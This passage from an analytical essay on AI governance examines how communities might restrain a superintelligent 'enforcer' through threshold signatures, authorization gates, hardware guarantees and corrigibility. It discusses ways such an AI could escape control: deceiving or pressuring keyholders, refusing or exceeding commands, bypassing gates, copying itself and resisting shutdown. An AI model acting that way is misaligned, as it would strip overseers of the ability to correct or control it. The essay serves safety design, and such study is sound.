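Keyholders need to be right, so a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to their situation than studies of political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. About 1,200 people took an online quiz in which correct answers earned money. Some chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for success or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When arguing for wrong answers, the model reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points and the human persuaders by 8.

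Telling people that a text is AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which shifted their views by nearly 10 points on average. The shift was about the same when the arguments were labeled as AI-written, although most participants believed the label.

These results don't show that a model could talk a council into signing a harmful order. The participants were ordinary people who spent a few minutes on questions they weren't responsible for. They had no staff, no opponents in the room and no duty to explain their choice afterwards. The label told them who had written the text, but an official could get a more specific warning that the adviser may be trying to deceive her. These differences suggest that officials would be harder to persuade.

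Other differences favour the enforcer. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which are far weaker than a superintelligence. The enforcer could also talk to the same nine holders for years, learn what persuades each of them, and concentrate on the five who are easiest to convince. The evidence supports treating persuasion as a realistic way to obtain signatures, but it doesn't show how often a superintelligence would succeed against prepared officials.

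### Checks that fail together

A league would probably add other safeguards, such as a court that reviews commands, an annual audit and a regular vote on whether to keep the enforcer. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a similar system, a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role alongside human governments, and argues that safeguards like these are less independent than they look.

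Rost draws a comparison with central banks. A central bank is accountable if outsiders can see what it does, it has to justify itself to a legislature, and someone can replace its leaders. One of these can be weak while the others work. A secretive bank may still have to answer hard questions, because legislators and their economists understand enough about inflation to ask them.

With a superintelligence, all three depend on the same limited human understanding. People may have its records, its justification and the power to punish it, but be unable to interpret the records, judge the justification or tell when punishment is due. Rost concludes that the checks then fail together. This holds even if the system sincerely tries to fulfil its mandate, because the overseers still can't tell whether it has succeeded. For the nine communities, a shared failure of understanding would expose every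 holder at once, like the flaw in Chainflip's networking library.

One objection is that Rost takes the standards from democratic theory, which demands reasons that citizens can understand, so anything defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can be met, but every institution that met them was made up of humans, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

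Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for examining AI systems might solve the first problem. If the second turns out to be rare, the argument is much weaker, but nobody yet knows how rare it will be.

The argument applies best to checks that require judgment, not to fixed limits that a gate can apply mechanically. People can also judge results without following the reasoning behind them, as patients do with doctors. Rost accepts that track records of results are the most promising basis for trust, but warns that it can be hard to know what would have happened otherwise, and that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use. If raids stop after a blockade, the communities need to know whether the blockade was the cause, and they need their own count of raids.

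### Five signatures on "restore order"

Holders can also sign a command that everyone can read but that leaves most of the choices to the enforcer. Suppose riots break out in the northern community, and five other communities sign a command to "restore order". The enforcer could arguably carry it out by sending mediators, imposing a curfew, arresting a thousand people or replacing the northern council.

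As a rough measure, suppose the enforcer can distinguish 1,024 possible responses. Choosing one takes ten yes-or-no decisions. If the phrase "restore order" rules out all but 256 responses, the communities have made two of those decisions and left eight to the enforcer. The count doesn't measure how important each decision is, but the enforcer is probably still the one choosing between mediators and mass arrests.

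Vague wording also makes a quorum easier to reach. If a command needs five signatures, three communities might want a curfew and two others might want only mediators. Neither proposal has enough support, but all five communities can sign "restore order", each expecting the policy it prefers. The enforcer then gets authority for a policy that might have failed if the communities had voted on it directly.

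Human governments offer a precedent. In September 2001 the US Congress authorized the president to use force against those he determined had planned or aided the attacks of 11 September. Only one member of Congress voted against it. Presidents relied on it in many countries for more than twenty years, including against Islamic State, which hardly any of those legislators could have had in mind. The vote was far above any plausible threshold, but later presidents made most of the decisions about where and against whom to use force.

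A superintelligence might stretch its instructions without any bad intent. Rost points out that complex problems rarely have clean boundaries, and that a system good at noticing connections has a reason to widen its remit. If hunger caused riots, restoring order might seem to require controlling the grain trade.

Signing a detailed plan instead would not help if it ran to 4,000 pages, because the communities would again have to trust a summary. A workable compromise is to sign an order that sets the outer limits. It could name the district and an end date, cap the number and length of detentions, forbid lethal force and leave the northern council in office. The communities would then make the decisions that matter most to them and leave most of the small ones to the enforcer.

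### Remedies for uninformed consent

The table estimates how five remedies would have fared, judging by how each attack worked. Nobody has tested them on a superintelligence.

| Remedy | At Bybit | At Binance | Against a persuasive enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent displays | Would probably have exposed the false transfer | Little use, because nobody reviewed each payment | Show what a command says, but not what it will cause |
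| Separate advisers | Could have decoded the instruction | Little use for automatic payments | Help if they have their own data |
| Waiting periods | Would have helped if someone had used the time to check | Could have stopped the note, but would have delayed customers' withdrawals | Allow time for outside evidence, and for more persuasion |
| Narrow command language | Could have excluded changes to the wallet's program | Could have excluded the note, but not false payments | Limits the damage even if every holder is deceived |
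| Rehearsal in simulation | Would have revealed the change of program | Would have revealed what the note allowed | Only as reliable as the model of society |

An independent display has to read the command from the device that will sign it. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, after putting malware on the computers of at least three developers. The developers had checked and simulated the transactions and found nothing wrong, because the infected computers displayed harmless transactions while sending different ones to the signing devices. For the enforcer, each community could buy its display from a different maker and compare the hash it shows with those the other communities see.

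Separate advisers can help people judge claims they can't check themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. When two AI models with access to the story argued for opposite answers, people chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. The models could quote the story in their arguments, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Communities judging a forecast would have no finished text to quote from, so their advisers would need separate sensors, archives and inspectors. The advisers also have to remain rivals, because the benefit disappears if they collude.

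A waiting period may weaken persuasion, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about two fifths of the change in opinion remained after a month. But in a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect had not faded after two months. A delay is more useful if the rules assign someone to look for objections during it, and if they bar the enforcer from lobbying the holders in the meantime.

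A narrow command language, with a fixed menu instead of free text, limits the harm holders can do if they misunderstand the situation and give a foolish order. But the menu will lack the right command in some unforeseen emergency, so the communities will want a way to add entries, and attackers will target that process. Rost suggests restricting a superintelligence's domain to matters where people can assess the outcomes, and the menu would be a natural place to put that restriction.

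Rehearsal works well for software, because a copy of a program behaves like the original. The Binance attackers practised their takeover on three wallets of their own, the last time about four hours before the theft. A simulation of nine societies would be much less faithful, and if the enforcer built it, the holders would again be relying on the enforcer's account. A small real trial is harder to fake. The enforcer could publish its predictions for prices, catches and protests, then close one harbour for a week, and the communities could collect the results themselves. A record of accurate predictions would be good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of honesty, because an enforcer that planned to deceive the communities about one important command would have good reason to be accurate about the small ones.

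## When the enforcer acts without a command

Deceiving five keyholders is a roundabout way for a superintelligence to get what it wants. If it already controls the ships, it can send them without asking anyone. This is the main objection to multi-key command, and it rests on three premises:

1. A signature scheme only settles which messages count as authorized.
2. It restrains an agent only if the agent's actions have to pass a gate, or if the agent is inclined to obey.
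3. A capable enforcer with a standing mandate may satisfy neither condition.

If all three are true, keys alone do not restrain the enforcer.

A signature scheme, almost by definition, only sorts messages into valid and invalid. Checking the toy signature (234, 21) means comparing two remainders, which by itself does nothing to a ship. Splitting the enforcer's weights among the communities does prevent it from running without a quorum, but in that design the communities' computers, rather than a signature check, control whether it runs at all.

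The claim that signatures work only through a gate or obedience is too strong when applied to humans. A bank clerk may face no physical barrier to paying out on an unsigned cheque and feel no loyalty to the bank, but still refuse because she expects to lose her job if she pays. Signatures support this kind of deterrence because everyone can check them. The communities could publish every command, so that anyone who saw the enforcer close a harbour without one would know it had broken the rules. But someone would then have to punish the enforcer, which is stronger than all nine communities together. Several enforcers could police one another, but they might collude, as Drexler feared AI advisers would. The claim still seems right for a single superintelligence.

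The last premise is only that the enforcer may escape both conditions, which is hard to deny. Nobody has built a gate around everything a superintelligence could do or shown how to train dependable obedience. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded instructions. Those agents were much weaker than the enforcer and may have erred for different reasons, but the incidents make it unwise to assume obedience.

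The objection therefore succeeds against keys alone. How much it matters depends on how good a gate or a disposition the communities can get.

### Four ways to disregard the keys

| What the enforcer does | Example | What the record of signatures shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a valid command | Five communities order the northern harbour closed, and the enforcer leaves it open | A valid order that had no effect |
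| Exceeds a command | It closes the harbour, then searches every northern house for weapons | A valid order that covers part of what happened |
| Acts with no command | It dissolves the northern council because it expects another raid | Nothing |
| Gains control of the keyholders | It tells five councils that it will patrol their coasts less often unless they sign | A valid order from holders who had little choice |

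A gate can block an action, but it can't make the enforcer perform one. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which describes a gate for AI agents that shop, book and pay on people's behalf. They prove that certain bad things never happen while a contract runs, but not that a requested action ever gets done. Their gate does penalize delay, by holding the agent's fee and refunding the client if the job isn't finished by the deadline. The communities have little to withhold from a superintelligence except its authority, and suspending that would leave their own coasts unguarded.

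The communities might want the enforcer to refuse some orders, such as one to take four neighbours' grain, even with five valid signatures. From outside, however, a principled refusal can look the same as a self-serving one. An enforcer that can neglect its duties without consequences can bargain by threatening to do so, as in the threat about coastal patrols. Leaving a refusal unpunished can therefore let the enforcer gain control of the keyholders.

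### Most enforcement happens between commands

Suppose the enforcer makes 2,000 decisions a day about patrols, inspections and which boats to stop, while the communities sign two commands a month. Signatures then cover 24 of about 730,000 decisions a year, or about one in 30,000. The enforcer ordinarily acts without a command, and this is a violation only when it goes beyond its standing mandate. Nobody can tell from the keys when that happens.

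The communities could abolish the mandate and require a quorum for every decision. If each decision took one minute to review, every community would need more than four clerks working eight-hour days. If each holder were unavailable a tenth of the time, about two decisions a day would fail for lack of five signatures. The enforcer also could not act against raiders until the fifth signature arrived, which might be after they had landed. The communities would probably automate their approval, with the same risks as at Binance.

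More seriously, protection would become optional. Five communities could let raiders plunder an unpopular neighbour by not signing the order to help. The ban on raids would no longer be a rule that everyone could rely on.

Varying the number of signatures with the seriousness of the act makes more sense. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose this in *AuthGuard-R* for robots that take instructions from a language model. A robot needs one operator's approval to drive down a public corridor, two approvals to enter a restricted area, and a k-of-n threshold of approvals to handle hazardous material. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe place, can be approved in advance. Similarly, the enforcer might need no signature to turn back a raiding boat, the threatened community's consent to hold it overnight, and five signatures to impose a blockade. Urgent measures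 beyond these limits could lapse after two days unless a quorum confirmed them.

An enforcer that judged how serious its own actions were could call any of them minor. Chepuri and Srivastava assign that judgment to ordinary software with fixed categories, so the language model can't lower an action's risk level by describing it differently. This works only if the enforcer's orders have to go through the software.

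### Anderson's reference monitor

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it worried that a malicious user would write a program to take over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out a defence called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism, which apply equally well to the enforcer's gate:

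- It must always be invoked. Every ship's engine and weapon has to respond only to orders that have passed the gate.
- It must be tamper-proof. The enforcer must not be able to change the gate's list of public keys, its clock or its program.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system would not have qualified as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

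Anderson also warned against relying on such testers, because a system's security is still unknown after they fail to break in. The problem is worse for a gate meant to hold a superintelligence, because human testers may miss attacks that the enforcer would find. This is a reason to prefer a mathematical proof that the gate's program is correct.

The monitor must always be invoked, and Anderson argued that any program exempt from its checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too has to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the enforcer used its standing mandate outside the gate, the communities would have to verify the enforcer itself, and it is far too complex for that. Every order to a ship should therefore pass through the gate, including orders given under the mandate. The gate would let routine orders through unsigned if they stayed within limits the communities had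 written beforehand.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's requirements to current AI agents and concludes that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. It also warns that a second AI model used as the monitor has to read the text of the action it is judging, so an attacker who controls that text may be able to influence the judgment. Communities that wanted to give commands in free text would be tempted to use such a monitor, and the enforcer would be unusually good at writing text that persuades it.

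No authorization program can guarantee that it is the only route to the machinery. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies what a high-risk AI action needs before it can proceed, assumes that each installation has no other route. If one ship has a maintenance port that the program doesn't control, the enforcer can use that ship without authorization.

### What researchers have built and tested

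*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate designed for the worst case, an AI of unlimited intelligence that is trying to cause a catastrophe. The AI sends its commands to a small rule-checking program on a separate computer, and only that program can control the machinery. The program can pass a command, block it or replace it with a safer one, for example by reducing a steering angle to the permitted maximum. The officials who write the rules sign them on offline devices, and the design can require signatures from any M of N people.

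The gate's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The AI and the machinery run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- People can write rules that prevent disaster if something enforces them fully.

From these assumptions and some idealized cryptography, Wang and colleagues prove that only acceptable commands reach the machinery. The assumption about rules already contains much of that conclusion, because the proof takes it to mean that some rule makes every command acceptable. The proof then shows that the gate applies the authentic rule, which is useful but leaves the harder problem of writing that rule.

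Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as a robot soldering the AI's output directly to the controls. This exclusion is even more of a problem when the AI is an enforcer, because one with its own ships and repair crews might well be able to do that. Wang and colleagues also treat trying every possible key as the only way to break a signature, which is too optimistic for the RSA and elliptic-curve schemes they suggest.

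In the main experiment, which was small, a modest language model called GPT-4o-mini planned routes across grids with roads and obstacles. Alone, the model succeeded 90 percent of the time on three-by-three maps and 10 percent on seven-by-seven maps. When the checker rejected moves off the road and let the model try again, the model succeeded every time. In other tests, the computer blocked altered rules from loading and denied a different program access to the controls. These results show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about an intelligent attacker, because GPT-4o-mini was only trying to cross the map.

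Chepuri and Srivastava tested the authorization gate against planners that an attacker had misled. An operator signs a mission, such as taking a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101, and the gate rejects any action outside that mission, even if it is physically harmless. In trials with false instructions from untrusted sources, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of 120 cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 actions. A separate test used eleven hand-written attacks and seven legitimate actions. A gate that checked only for physical safety let all eleven attacks through, but adding the authorization gate stopped them without blocking any legitimate action.

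The trials are good evidence for putting the restraint outside the model, because the gate worked equally well with both models even though they behaved very differently. However, the trials were software tests on fairly weak planners, and nobody attacked the gate's own computer. The developers also meant a robot to return to base only if its battery was low, but they mistakenly left that condition out of the signed mission, so the gate approved a return it should have stopped.

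The proofs assume that the attacker has fewer than the required number of approval keys and can't tamper with the gate, its clock or its estimate of the robot's position. If the sensors place the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate can approve an action meant for Room 101 that the robot then performs in Room 103. This weakness is serious in the enforcer's case because the enforcer would probably run most of the cameras and radar the gate relied on. The gate, like the communities' advisers, would therefore need separate sensors.

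*Proof-Carrying Contracts* partly addresses the difficulty of writing rules. The parties state conditions that must always hold, such as staying within a travel budget of 2,000 euros, instead of listing the permitted actions. The agent may propose any action, but it must attach a mathematical proof that the action keeps the conditions true. The gate only checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. This suits a superintelligence because the more capable party does the harder work and nobody has to trust that party.

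The guarantee covers every possible agent, including a hostile one, and Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their proofs by computer. The proofs assume that the agent can affect protected things only through the gate, that the gate's records match the world, and that the conditions express what the parties want. The last assumption would fail if the communities wanted their ships kept safe but required only that the enforcer never hold more than forty, because it could sink the forty-first and still meet the condition.

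### Persuasion, research and copies elsewhere

An authorization gate needs a definite point where a decision becomes an action, as it does at a ship's engine. Much of what a superintelligence can do has no such point.

Persuasion is the clearest example. The gate could limit whom the enforcer talks to and for how long, or restrict its messages to forms with numbers in them. But it can't predict how a true sentence will affect its reader. Such limits on speech would also make the enforcer less able to warn of a raid or explain a mistake.

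Research is also difficult to control. The enforcer might design a cheaper engine that a community then builds, and nothing would reach the gate because people did the building. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether a powerful actor could reassure others by keeping its AI systems from having certain threatening abilities, and points out that systems without those abilities could still contribute to general research that would help overpower an adversary. The communities could require separate experts to examine each design, but the experts might miss a hidden purpose.

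A gate built around the ships would not control a copy of the enforcer on someone else's computers. To prevent that, the communities would need control over the computers that could run it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees aim to provide this control. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a rule-enforcing processor in each chip's sealed enclosure could keep a model's weights encrypted whenever they leave the enclosure, so that only approved chips could run the model. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

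The communities could control the chips' rules with their own threshold instead of the quorum of states discussed earlier. The scheme assumes that the enclosures can resist attacks by governments, that the chips contain no hidden flaws, and that inspectors watch the factories so that nobody makes unguarded chips. So far, it has produced designs and cost estimates, but not a finished device tested against such attacks.

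Even if the device worked, it would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that built-in versions would displace unguarded chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Retrofitting existing chips would be quicker, but the added equipment might be easier to detach. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that putting all enforcement in one processor makes physical protection easier but creates a single point of failure.

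The proposal covers only large concentrations of computing power, and its developers expect determined groups to find some unguarded chips. That may be acceptable if dangerous models need enormous data centres, but it would be much less reassuring if a superintelligence learned to run a useful copy of itself on ordinary computers. The chips also can't detect how people use a result. For example, searching a program for security flaws takes much the same computation whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them.

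### Limiting options or shaping motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation control, which shapes its motives. A gate is a form of option control, while obedience is a matter of motivation control. If an AI never has an option with a real chance of leading to a takeover, its motives don't matter for that danger. Carlsmith thinks researchers have paid too little attention to this possibility.

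He nevertheless doubts that people could restrict a full superintelligence with help only from weaker AI systems. It might find strategies that no human would think of, or that people would not recognize until too late. Guarding against these would probably require other advanced AI systems, and if those systems could cooperate with the enforcer, they could take over together.

He also points out that occasional inspection is weak protection. If people check one action in a thousand and a takeover needs only five actions, they have a 99.5 percent chance of missing all five. A gate that checks every order to every ship avoids this problem, but it covers only those orders.

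Good motives would also guide the enforcer's persuasion, research and copies of itself, where an authorization gate is weakest. But those motives have to hold the first time the enforcer gets a real opportunity to seize power. The communities can't safely test this in advance, and good behaviour until then would prove little about the enforcer's honesty, just as a record of accurate small forecasts would.

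### Designing an enforcer that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible in *Corrigibility* (2015) if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They argue that rational agents resist such interventions by default, because an agent that lets people switch it off or change its goals usually achieves less of what it currently wants. The standard test case is a shutdown button. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the AI should stop when someone presses the button, avoid preventing or causing the press, ensure that any AI it builds behaves the same way, and otherwise pursue its goal.

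A simple example shows why these requirements conflict. Suppose the enforcer values finishing its work at 100 and stopping early at 0. It then has a reason to disable the button. If its designers raise the value of stopping to 120, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening the communities. If they set both values at 100, it has no reason to disable the button or get it pressed, but also no reason to repair it if it breaks. Soares and colleagues analysed several more sophisticated proposals, but none demonstrably met all their requirements.

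A keyholder signing a command is like someone pressing an AI's shutdown button. The requirement that the AI not cause a press then becomes a ban on the enforcer manipulating keyholders into signing, and the requirement that it not prevent one becomes a ban on obstructing them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Similarly, an enforcer that discovered an error in a blockade order should be free to ask the communities to cancel it. It seems safer to let the enforcer ask only for commands that reduce its powers, although it could still do harm by persuading people to call off a rescue.

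Newer work claims more success. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method for modifying any goal so that the AI accepts updates to it. The method meets every requirement except the one about new AI systems, which an extension addresses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a small set of values that guarantees corrigibility in a formal game where the human and the AI may each know things the other doesn't. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which are neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time and so have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

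These results concern agents whose preferences the designer can specify. Developers train current AI systems on examples and can't simply read off the resulting preferences. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about training, and suggests that rewarding deference could make corrigibility stable, so that a mostly corrigible AI would help preserve it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this suggestion seriously but conjectures that AI systems will by default treat their goals as settled. Neither view has evidence from a superintelligence.

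### When an uncertain enforcer would ask first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed in 2017 that an AI can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, the AI wants to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that the AI allows intervention because it treats the human's choice as information about its own objective.

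Suppose the enforcer thinks a curfew has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting immediately has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the keyholders never made mistakes, they would approve the curfew only if it would do good. Asking them would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the enforcer would ask before acting.

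Real keyholders make mistakes. Suppose a five-of-nine quorum is right 90 percent of the time, as in one of the earlier examples. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 7, which is still more than acting alone. But if the enforcer is 99 percent sure that the curfew is good, acting alone is worth 9.8 and asking only 8.9. When the possible good and harm are equal, the enforcer should ask only if the quorum is wrong less often than the enforcer would be. A superintelligence would presumably be wrong less often than the quorum about many things, so its reason to defer would weaken as its abilities grew.

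The enforcer might still ask before acting. Even if it understood fish stocks and riots perfectly, it could be uncertain about what the communities value, and they might be better judges of that. The danger is an enforcer that is confident and mistaken, because it would calculate that asking was pointless in exactly the cases where the keyholders should stop it.

The game also assumes that the AI already wants to serve human interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that getting an AI to want this is an unsolved problem. Even a well-meaning AI may have other ways to learn what people want, which *The Veto Variable* notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized. The AI might then disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. An enforcer that could predict all nine votes from the communities' private letters would have less reason to hold a vote. *The Oversight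 Game* cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown, and the enforcer would usually know far more than the keyholders.

### Whom an obedient enforcer should obey

If the communities solve these problems and get an enforcer that reliably follows legitimate commands, keys would matter more, because the enforcer would still need a way to tell whose commands are legitimate. If it followed anyone who sounded official, a clerk or an intruder could direct it. It would be choosing its own commanders if it decided for itself who spoke for the communities.

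The enforcer accepts any unexpired order with five valid signatures. If two rival councils both claim to govern the eastern community, it doesn't have to pick a side, at least until the league decides whether to replace the eastern key. The threshold also guards against capture, which matters more because the enforcer, unlike a human soldier, would never refuse a valid order.

An enforcer that simply wanted valid signatures could get them by threatening key holders or stealing keys. It should instead treat signatures as evidence of what the communities have decided, so that a signature it had extorted would not count. But if it could reject signatures it considered coerced, it could also reject ones it found inconvenient. A narrower rule would let it delay a suspicious command for a few days and publish its reasons, then require it to obey if a quorum signed again. The delay would have to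 be shorter for commands to stop an action. Otherwise, the enforcer could prolong a blockade by claiming that someone had threatened the people who wanted to end it.
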